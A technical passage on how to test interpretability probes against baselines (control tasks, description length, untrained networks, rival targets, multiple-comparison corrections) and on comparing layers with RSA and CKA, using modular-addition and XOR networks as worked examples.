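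Let $x$ be uniform over a full period, from 0 to $2\pi$. For any value of $h$ above zero, $t$ is equally likely to be $+\sqrt h$ or $-\sqrt h$, so its mean given $h$ is zero. For any probe $g$, the cross term in the squared error then vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t - g(h))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[t^2] + \mathbb{E}[g(h)^2] \ge \mathbb{E}[t^2] = \tfrac12.$$

Squaring removes the sign of $t$, so no probe can recover it from $h$. The best prediction of $t$ is always 0, which gives $R^2 = 0$. A probe that can square its input predicts $h$ from $t$ exactly, because $h = t^2$. A linear fit fails in both directions, since $\mathbb{E}[\sin^3 x] = 0$.

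A probe tests whether the target is a function of the layer, not whether the layer is a function of the target. The second is closer to what Gao and colleagues meant by considering functions of the target. A probe's result also depends on the inputs. If $x$ ran only from 0 to $\pi$, the sine would never be negative, so a probe that takes square roots would recover it exactly.

The same thing can happen with modular sums. Suppose a layer holds only $\cos(2\pi c_1/59)$, without the sine. This is an exact function of $c_1$, but it has the same value for $c_1$ and $59 - c_1$. The best possible classifier correctly classifies $c_1 = 0$ and one value from each of the 29 pairs, so its accuracy is 30/59, or 51%. When a strong probe stalls at such a level, coarser targets are worth testing, such as which pair $c_1$ belongs to.

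Researchers can also run the regression backwards, predicting the layer's activations from the target. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, do this to measure how much of a layer's variance a set of known quantities explains. They transformed two random numbers with 256 random cosines and fed the result into a small network. A linear probe could recover the two numbers from the network's 1,024 output activations whether or not they had trained the network. But the numbers explained only about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's activations, compared with 78% after training and 99% after training with a penalty on large weights.

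Their backward regression is linear, so it gives a low score to a layer that depends on the target nonlinearly. Coding a target like $c_1$ as a one-hot vector avoids this. The prediction for each value is then the layer's mean activation for that value, and $R^2$ is 1 only if the layer depends on nothing but $c_1$. Model L's first block must still score below 1 because its output also has to hold $b$, so a low backward score is not evidence that a value is missing.

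### Keeping the probe simple

Many researchers still prefer linear probes because a simple probe is less able to solve the task by itself. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this reason, as well as the practical one that nonlinear probes raised accuracy but led to the same conclusions.

But requiring a probe to be linear restricts it much less on a wide layer than on a narrow one, because a weighted sum of more activations can express more functions of the input, even if the activations are random. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe on the untrained network was almost perfect once the layer had about 100 activations.

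The rule also needs a reason to stop at linear. Lee and Kondor look for one in the fact that a layer's axes are arbitrary: a network could rotate or stretch its last hidden layer and undo the change in its output weights. A fair family of probes should therefore be able to express the same predictions after any such change. They prove that if a family has this property, is closed under addition and has finitely many coefficients, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and the next step up is degree 2, which adds products of pairs of activations. (MLPs of a fixed width fall outside the theorem, because the sum of two of them needs twice the width. And the argument about axes is exact only for the last hidden layer.)

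Going from a linear probe to a full quadratic one, to predict 59 classes from 128 activations, raises the number of coefficients from 7,611 to 494,715, with fewer than 3,000 training inputs to fit them. In the agreement experiment, the full quadratic probe was nearly perfect on its training data but scored only 0.819 to 0.872 on new data. The probe with a single product did better, so a more powerful probe doesn't guarantee a higher score.

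### Charging for what the probe has to learn

One can measure how much the probe has to learn instead of limiting it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, the message can be short.

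The easiest version to compute is the online code. Divide the $n$ labels into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first block without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on the larger set, and so on. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \;\sum_{j=t_{s-1}+1}^{t_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

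where $q_{s-1}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_{s-1}$ labels, and $y_j$ and $h_j$ are the label and the activations for input $j$. Nobody has to send the probe itself, since Bob can train his own copy. A probe that needs many examples pays for it through the poor predictions it makes early on.

Here is an invented example for $c_1$, with 1,600 labels and two layers:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has seen | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
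|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total bits** | | **868** | **2,918** |

Sending every label without a probe would take 9,412 bits. Layer B's code is more than three times as long as layer A's, because its probe needed 800 examples to predict as well as layer A's probe did after 400, and predicted much worse until then. The two probes predict equally well in the last row of blocks, so a researcher who tested only the finished probes would call the layers equal.

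Voita and Titov found real cases of this with the language model ELMo. From its context-free word vectors, an MLP predicted parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy and arbitrary tags, one for each word, with 96.3%. Judged by accuracy, the vectors seem to encode the arbitrary tags better. Code length gives the more sensible order, with 173 kilobits for parts of speech and 302 for the arbitrary tags. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight, but the code was never shorter for them. A second version of the method includes the probe's weights directly in the description length and prunes the neurons the probe doesn't need. The pruned probe kept 33 and 49 neurons in its two hidden layers for parts of speech, and 214 and 137 for the arbitrary tags.

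This suits the problem with Model E well. An MLP should need many more examples to learn modular addition from $a$ and $b$ than to read $c_1$ from a few clean circles. But code length also depends on the type of probe, the training method and the number of labels, so comparisons are not very informative unless all three are fixed.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit on the probe into the definition of information. Let $\mathcal V$ be the class of probes allowed. The uncertainty that remains is that of the best probe in the class,

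$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(t \mid r)\big],$$

and the usable information is the amount by which the representation reduces it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible probe, this is mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear maps with fixed Gaussian noise, this is the $R^2$ of an ordinary linear regression times the variance of the target, up to a constant.

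Usable information can grow from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. In the exclusive-or network, with all four inputs equally likely and linear softmax probes, the raw inputs contain 0 usable bits about exclusive or and the middle layer contains 1. For an unrestricted probe, both contain 1 bit.

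This gives an exact meaning to the claim that a value first becomes decodable at some layer, once $\mathcal V$ is specified, but it gives no basis for choosing $\mathcal V$. Usable information also doesn't measure how much data the probe needs. As the number of labels grows, the online code's length per label approaches $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$, if training finds the best probe in the class. For a finite number of labels, the description length also includes the extra bits needed to encode labels before the probe has learned to predict them well.

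### Reporting a curve instead of a score

Since the score depends on the probe's capacity and on the amount of training data, the sensible thing is to vary both and report the results:

1. Choose the layers to compare, and include the network's input in a simple form, such as one-hot vectors for $a$ and $b$ joined together.
2. Use the same target coding for every probe. Otherwise a change from regression to classification will look like an effect of capacity.
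3. Train a linear probe, one with a few products, and MLPs with, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 hidden units.
4. Train each on growing subsets of the data, for example 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the inputs, and tune the penalty separately each time.
5. Plot the accuracy and the bits per label on the same held-out inputs, with one curve for each layer and probe. Add up the online code if a single number is needed.

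On Model E, probes trained on the output of block 1 should be compared with probes trained on the raw inputs. If an MLP with 30 units recovers $c_1$ from the block's output when trained on 10% of the inputs, and an MLP with 300 units fails to recover it from the raw inputs when trained on 80%, then block 1 does most of the computation of $c_1$. If the curves for the two kinds of probe coincide, the probe does most of that computation. An intermediate result would show how much of the sum remains to be computed after block 1.

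Varying the sample size also helps to rule out memorisation. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) shows that if the network contains no information about a set of yes-or-no labels, a probe whose weights store $P$ bits can exceed 50% accuracy on $N$ training examples by at most order $\sqrt{P/N}$. With enough data, a small probe therefore can't reach accuracy far above 50% by memorising alone. But the bound doesn't rule out a probe that computes the target from the input, because the rule for doing so may take very few bits to store.

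*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports how early the error falls as the number of labels grows, a measure much like the online code. To examine probe capacity, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed a robot-control model for the fraction of a task remaining. They trained MLPs of increasing size on true labels and on shuffled ones. The gap between the two stayed large even for the biggest MLPs, so the probes weren't just memorising.

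Even a good curve doesn't show which part of the input the probe relies on. Bhardwaj and colleagues' linear probe predicted a robot's progress on its task with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but its output barely changed when they changed the object named in the instructions and kept the images the same. The probe had apparently learned to judge progress from the images alone.

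## Checking a probe's score against baselines

A probe may predict $c_1$ from a layer with high accuracy for reasons other than the network having made $c_1$ available there. The probe may have learned to compute the sum itself, an untrained network might give the same score, the layer may hold many other functions of the input equally well, or the score may be the highest of many by chance. Each explanation implies that some other score should also be high, and a baseline is a measurement of that other score.

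### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much a probe can learn without help from what the network has learned. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the activations of ELMo. They built the control task as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
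2. Give every occurrence of the word this tag, regardless of context.
3. Train the same probe on the new tags and test it on held-out sentences.

ELMo can't have learned these tags, because they are random. But they are also consistent, so a probe can learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and what it memorises carries over to new sentences. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

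$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo's first layer, the results in per cent were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by over 21 points on the control task, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did little to improve the MLPs' selectivity, whereas cutting the hidden layer to 10 units improved it a lot. A selectivity near or below zero is a bad result. When Hewitt and Liang trained an MLP to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically, it scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity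 of −0.7 points.

The control score also depends on the layer, since a probe can only memorise a word's tag if it can identify the word from the layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. The probe reached 74.48% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy can be attributed to the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang used the same dependence to compare layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is harder to read there. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when one compares different probes on the same layer.

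A control task measures memorisation only if something learned in training can carry over to the test inputs. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, probed a vision-language model for its answers to 191 multiple-choice questions. As a control, they assigned each question one of four letters at random. No probe can predict the random letter of a question it has not seen, so the expected control accuracy is 25% for every probe. Such a control can expose leakage between training and test data, but it can't measure the probe's capacity. The random letters were also evenly distributed, whereas the right answer was A for 71 of the 191 questions, so always answering A would have scored 37% on the real task.

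Probes that predict numerical targets also need a baseline. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets among the inputs ten times, divides the probe's error by its average error on the shuffled targets, and subtracts the result from 1. The score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than on shuffled data. It is convenient for regression, but it resembles $R^2$ more than selectivity.

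For $c_1$, a random label for each pair $(a, b)$ would be just as uninformative, because each pair occurs only once. Renaming the 59 classes wouldn't help either, since a softmax probe learns renamed classes equally easily. A better control is to draw a random permutation $\pi$ of the numbers 0 to 58 and use the target

$$t_\pi = (a + \pi(b)) \bmod 59.$$

This target follows a rule that a powerful probe could learn, and each of its values occurs 59 times, as with $c_1$. Given one-hot vectors for $a$ and $b$, it is exactly as hard to learn as $c_1$, because only the names of the values of $b$ have changed. But computing it would not have helped the network with its task. If a probe on Model E scored 100% on $c_1$ and also on several such targets, the probe would probably be doing the sums itself.

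### Shuffling labels within groups

Sometimes a researcher suspects that a probe may be using a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) let language models solve questions by writing out their reasoning and recorded the activation vector at each token. They then inserted each vector into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and used a linear probe to predict from the vector whether the answer would be correct. Vectors from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position.

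To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among all vectors at the same position, separately for each task and layer. This kept each position's success rate but randomised which questions' vectors were labelled as successes there. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only what position predicts. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probes scored about 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B, another language model, with the real labels, against 0.55 and 0.53 with shuffled labels. Mean selectivity was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position explains only a small part of the scores.

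The Qwen probe failed on questions about causal judgement, where it scored only 0.524, with a selectivity of 0.042. Its selectivity was slightly negative against another control, which gave each position a single random label.

Vectors from the same chain of reasoning are also strongly correlated, so Mehrafarin and Konstas kept each question's vectors together when they split the data. Otherwise a probe could have recognised a test question from its other vectors in the training set.

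### Untrained networks and raw inputs

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does a similar test on BERT with random weights. It runs the network on 300 sentences from film reviews and averages the activations over each sentence. Some principal components of these averages correlate at $p < 0.05$ with whether the review is positive, and a simple probe predicts this better than chance on held-out sentences. The paper deliberately doesn't correct for the number of correlations tested, and according to the paper, they probably wouldn't survive such a correction.

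The probe's success needs no exotic explanation. Random layers scramble the input but don't erase it, so a review containing "wonderful" still produces different activations from one containing "dreadful". Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline for a claim about what the network has learned. A better one is the same analysis on the same architecture with untrained weights, and the paper's appendix turns this into a test:

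1. Compute the probe's score $T$ on the trained network.
2. Reinitialise the weights $B$ times. Each time, record new activations, fit a new probe and compute its score $T_b$.
3. Compute the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper uses 100 and finds that much of the apparent evidence disappears:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks.
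- For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significantly better.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the paper kept the trained embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised only its blocks. The embeddings alone already gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random blocks lowered this to 0.38 by the last layer, while trained blocks raised it slightly, so the final layers were clearly better than the baseline. Most of the geography was nevertheless in the embeddings.

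Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all. To test whether block 1 of Model E computes $c_1$, one would keep the trained embeddings and randomise only that block. The paper lists random rotations of a representation among its options, but these are useless as baselines for ridge regression, which makes the same predictions after any rotation because its weights can undo the rotation without growing. Similarity scores also need checking against random networks, and causal methods have produced plausible explanations of random networks too.

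If a probe scores about the same on a trained layer and a random network, the trained layer may still contain the information, and training may still have made a difference. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe could rely more on recognising individual words in the untrained network.

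Probing the raw input takes even less compute and can be enough to undermine a claim. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined attempts to use a model's activations to measure whether it recognises that it is being tested. On the 400 prompts used for scoring, a classifier that only counted words distinguished test prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993. A high score from activations on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model represents being tested.

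For $c_1$, the raw-input baseline for a linear probe can be calculated in advance. Given one-hot vectors for $a$ and $b$, a softmax probe gives class $j$ a score of the form $f_j(a) + g_j(b)$. Every value of $c_1$ occurs exactly once with each $a$ and once with each $b$, so neither $a$ nor $b$ alone makes any class more likely. The best fit to all 3,481 inputs gives every class a probability of 1/59, since the loss is convex and its gradient is zero at that point. On held-out inputs, the probe can do worse than guessing, because for each $a$, the test values of $c_1$ are exactly those missing from the training data. This might explain the accuracies of about 1% that Gao and colleagues found in Model E's third block. The baseline also means a linear probe that predicts $c_1$ perfectly can't be doing so from one-hot inputs. The argument doesn't cover MLP probes, which can learn interactions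 between $a$ and $b$.

### Estimation error and mismatched claims

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two mistakes, both of which the random BERT network illustrates. *Estimation error* means that the number is unreliable, for example because it would change with another sample or random seed, or because the analysis doesn't account for how many correlations were tested. The scattered correlations below 0.05 are mostly estimation errors. A *mismatch* means that the number is accurate but measures something other than what the researcher claims. The paper's example is reporting that a concept is linearly decodable as evidence that the network computes it.

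More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, but they don't fix a mismatch between what a probe's score measures and what it is meant to test. The modular sums have only 3,481 possible inputs, so one can run the network on all of them and know exactly how well a given probe does on average. Even a perfect score would not show whether the network computed $c_1$ or merely kept $a$ and $b$ in a form from which the probe could compute it. Comparisons with random networks help with some mismatches, because they separate what training added from what was already there. They don't help when training has made many functions of the input easier to decode, including the hypothesised one.

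### Rival functions

To test for this last possibility, one can probe for functions that resemble the target but that the hypothesis gives the network no reason to compute. The following is a proposed design, not a published experiment. For $c_1 = (a+b) \bmod 59$, two natural rivals are

$$r_1 = (a - b) \bmod 59 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_2 = (a + 2b) \bmod 59.$$

Both rival targets take 59 values, each 59 times, and neither can be guessed from $a$ or $b$ alone. Guessing rates and class frequencies therefore can't explain a difference in score. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on $c_1$ and both rivals, with the same coding, data split and penalty. If $c_1$ scores 100% and the rivals stay near 1.7%, the layer specifically encodes $c_1$. If all three score about equally well, the layer probably just preserves the input, and the probe's success with $c_1$ isn't evidence for the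 hypothesis.

The first rival tests for something that the random permutations $\pi$ would probably miss. Suppose the layer holds $a$ and $b$ separately, each as a point on a circle. With $w = 2\pi k/59$ for a frequency $k$ (here $\pi$ is the usual constant),

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\cos w(a-b) = \cos wa \cos wb + \sin wa \sin wb.$$

A probe that can multiply activations could compute either $c_1$ or its rival $r_1$ from the same products, with only a sign changed. It would fail on most random permutations, so it would look selective even though the layer hadn't added anything. Testing the probe on $r_1$ would reveal this. If even a *linear* probe decodes both $c_1$ and $r_1$, the layer may already contain the products. That would be a step towards $c_1$, but the layer still wouldn't represent the sum any more than the difference.

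Three details affect the interpretation:

- A layer that really does compute $c_1$ may also keep $b$, as the first block of Model L has to. Together they determine both rivals, since $r_1 = (c_1 - 2b) \bmod 59$ and $r_2 = (c_1 + b) \bmod 59$. A powerful probe could then decode all three. The comparison should therefore use the weakest probe that recovers $c_1$.
- A rival must not be useful to the network. The next step of the task adds $b$ to $c_1$, so a network might form something close to $r_2$ in its second block. There, $(a + 5b) \bmod 59$ would be a safer choice.
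- A rival must not be the target under another name. For example, $(2a + 2b) \bmod 59$ only renames the values of $c_1$, so a softmax probe would do equally well on both.

### Searching many layers

Gao and colleagues searched 93 representations for each target. If none of them contained the target and one tested each at $p < 0.05$, the expected number of false positives would be

$$93 \times 0.05 = 4.65.$$

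With 93 tests at the 5% level, the expected number of false positives is about 4.7, even if the tests are correlated, as tests on neighbouring layers are. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{93}$, or 99.2%. Correlation lowers that probability but makes false positives cluster in consecutive layers, which can look like a stage of the network. Searching for all three sums triples the expected number of false positives to about 14.

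The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/93 = 0.00054$. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. But with $B$ random networks, the p-value can't fall below $1/(B+1)$, so meeting this threshold requires at least 1,859 of them. Treating the whole search as one analysis requires fewer. This method takes the best score across all 93 representations for each random network, then compares the trained network's best score with these maxima. Twenty random networks are then enough to reach $p = 0.048$.

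Noël shows how much a probe's score can depend on choosing the best layer. Published studies of whether models recognise when they are being tested had scored each model by the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5. Noël recomputed one study's directions after randomly swapping the two prompts in each contrasting pair, which makes the directions meaningless, and again took the best layer. Across four models and two prompt formats, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The best layer also changed when Noël resampled the prompts, typically ranging over about a quarter of the network's depth.

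The comparison also has to repeat the steps that could have produced the score, such as fitting the probe. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) simulated tests for whether a model had seen a benchmark during training, using cases where it had not. The false-positive rate was 2% for a test that shuffled the labels and refitted the probe each time, and up to 9% for one that resampled the items but kept the original probe. The baseline is itself an estimate, which adds uncertainty. On real models, Braun's only significant result went from $p = 0.0075$ to $p = 0.0745$ after allowing for the baseline's variability.

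None of these corrections would change much for the perfect scores on Models L and E. With 696 held-out inputs and a guessing rate of 1/59, an accuracy of about 2.7% is enough for $p < 0.05$, or about 3.6% after the Bonferroni correction. The correction matters for weak scores, but even a score that passes it at 3.6% would be poor evidence that a layer computes $c_1$. The size of the score relative to those of the control task, the random networks and the rivals is more informative than its p-value.

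### What to report

- The probe, the target coding, the penalty and the data split, including which inputs the split keeps together.
- The score at every layer searched, next to the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.
- The control task, how it assigns labels, and what a probe could carry over from training to test inputs.
- The score after shuffling labels within groups, for each shortcut that seems plausible.
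- The same probe's score on the raw input.
- The scores on at least 20 untrained networks, and which weights were random.
- The scores for rival functions with the same number and frequency of values as the target.
- The number of representations, targets, codings and probes tried, and the correction for searching them.
- The exact claim: decodability, first decodability at this layer, or use by the network.

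## Comparing a layer directly with the function's outputs: RSA and CKA

A probe is trained to map the layer to the target, so some of its score may come from that training. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) require no training and measure whether inputs with similar activations in the layer also have similar values of the hypothesised function.

### The two procedures

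Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced RSA in neuroscience in 2008. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe its general form for two networks. With the target in place of the second network, the steps are:

1. Record the layer's activations for $n$ inputs.
2. For each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of inputs, compute the distance between the two activation vectors.
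3. For the same pairs, compute the distance between the two coded target values.
4. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The researcher chooses the distance and the correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation to compare activation patterns and Spearman's rank correlation to compare the two lists of distances. A target with one number per input has no pattern to correlate, so it needs an ordinary distance. If $c_1$ is one-hot, the target distance takes only two values, one for pairs with the same $c_1$ and one for the rest. The 3,481 inputs form 6,056,940 pairs, and one pair in 60 has the same $c_1$. RSA then tests whether inputs with the same $c_1$ lie closer together in the layer than inputs with different $c_1$.

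Linear CKA uses inner products instead of distances:

1. Put the activations in a matrix $H$ and the coded target in a matrix $Y$, with one row per input, and subtract the column means from both.
2. Compute the $n \times n$ similarity matrices $K = HH^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. An entry is large and positive if two inputs deviate from the average in the same direction.
3. Compute

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top H\|_F^2}{\|H^\top H\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

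where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The second form is cheaper when inputs outnumber units. For a layer of 128 activations, it needs a $128 \times 128$ matrix instead of one with 12 million entries. The score is 0 if no unit correlates with any column of the target, and 1 if $K$ and $L$ are proportional.

CKA is a form of RSA that uses squared Euclidean distances, subtracts the row and column means from each distance matrix, and compares the results with a cosine instead of a correlation. This holds because the subtraction turns the distance matrix into $-2K$. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *Centered Kernel Distance* to extend their results on CKA-like distances to RSA.

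### A worked example on four inputs

The exclusive-or network has only four possible inputs, so one can do the whole comparison by hand. Its middle layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so its activations for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The target outputs for these inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

For RSA, the six distances are:

| Pair of inputs | Distance in the layer | Distance in the target |
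|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 and 11 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1.41 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is exactly 0, and the Pearson correlation is 0.06. The inputs 01 and 10 share a target value and have the same representation in the layer, as they should. But 00 and 11, which also share a target value, are further apart than any other pair.

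For CKA, centring the activations and the target gives these similarity matrices (scaled up to avoid fractions, which doesn't affect the score):

$$16K = \begin{pmatrix} 17 & 1 & 1 & -19 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & -3 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & -3 \\ -19 & -3 & -3 & 25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 4L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The products of matching entries add up to 16. The squared entries add up to 1,680 and 16, so

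$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16}{\sqrt{1680 \times 16}} \approx 0.098.$$

Yet a linear probe reads exclusive or from this layer without error. The same calculation for other targets gives:

| Target | $R^2$ of a linear probe | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 1 | 0.10 |
| $x_1$ alone | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| $x_2$ alone | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Whether both inputs are 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

CKA ranks $x_1$, which the layer has half lost, far above exclusive or, which it holds perfectly.

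### Where CKA comes from

CKA began as a way to choose a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. In 2001 Cristianini and colleagues proposed kernel-target alignment, a score that compares a kernel's similarity matrix with one built from the correct labels, in which the entry for two inputs is the product of their labels. *Insights from Classifying Visual Concepts with Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as vectors. So CKA was originally used with a hypothesised function on one side, and was only later used to compare two networks.

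Kernel alignment originally had no centring. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) added it and gave an example of why it matters. Suppose a layer assigns similarity 1 to inputs with the same label and 0 to inputs with different labels, which is the best a layer can do. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs have the label $-1$, the uncentred alignment is $\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$, which is only 0.71 when the classes are balanced. With centring, the alignment is 1 for every $\alpha$.

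Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, applied CKA to the layers of 36 image classifiers, with the correct labels as the target. On average, the score rose from each layer to the next, much as probe accuracy does. One network scored nearly 1 in its last two layers on the training images but classified only 75.2% of test images correctly. Across the networks, test accuracy correlated at 0.85 with the last layer's CKA on test images and at 0.53 with its CKA on training images. Computing CKA involves no fitting, but the network itself was fitted to its training data, so held-out inputs are preferable here too.

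### CKA also depends on the target coding

Take again a layer that holds $c_1$ as a point on a circle of frequency 5 and nothing else. Its two directions have equal variance. A one-hot target has 58 directions of equal variance, which include these two, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{58}} \approx 0.19.$$

| Coding of $c_1$ | CKA with the layer |
|---|---|
| Integer | 0.02 |
| One-hot vector | 0.19 |
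| Circle of frequency 5 | 1 |
| Circle of frequency 1 | 0 |

A researcher who expects a score near 1 from a layer that computes $c_1$ would reject this layer unless they guessed the frequency. A softmax probe needs only the class labels, not the frequency. With CKA, it is worth trying each of the 29 circles separately and correcting for the number of attempts.

Other information in the layer also lowers the score. The first block of Model L has to pass on $b$ along with $c_1$. If a layer represented both on circles of the same size, its CKA with the correct circle for $c_1$ would be 0.71. If the circle for $b$ were three times as wide, the score would fall to 0.11, even though the circle for $c_1$ was unchanged.

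### Changes that leave the scores the same

| Change to the layer | RSA, correlation between patterns | RSA, Euclidean distance | Linear CKA | Least-squares probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | same | same | same | same |
| Multiply all activations by one positive number | same | same | same | same |
| Rotate or reflect the activation space | changes | same | same | same |
| Add a different constant to each unit | changes | same | same | same |
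| Stretch some directions more than others | changes | changes | changes | same |

The difference in the last row causes most of the disagreement between probes and similarity measures. Suppose we replace the exclusive-or network's two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, with $h_1 - 2h_2$ and $h_1/10$. The new layer carries the same information, and the next layer's weights could be adjusted to give the same output as before. A linear probe still has an $R^2$ of 1, but CKA with exclusive or rises from 0.098 to over 0.999.

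*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which made CKA popular for comparing networks, argues that a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps, even though the next layer can undo them. The paper proves that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all such maps gives the same score to every layer whose activation vectors are linearly independent. It also notes that gradient descent is sensitive to the stretching these maps can cause, and that networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on their high-variance directions.

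Their main test used ten small image classifiers with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which is unaffected by invertible linear maps, at most 10.6%. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. This is good evidence that variance helps to identify matching layers, but it doesn't show that variance indicates which functions a layer computes.

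### CKA as a variance-weighted probe

For a target with one number per input, the relation between the two scores is exact. Let $v$ be the centred target divided by its length. Let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ be the unit-length eigenvectors of $K$, which are the layer's principal directions over inputs. Their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are proportional to the variance along each direction.

An unregularised linear probe can produce any combination of the $u_i$ with $\lambda_i > 0$. Its best prediction of $v$ is the projection $\sum_i (u_i \cdot v)\,u_i$, so on the inputs used for fitting,

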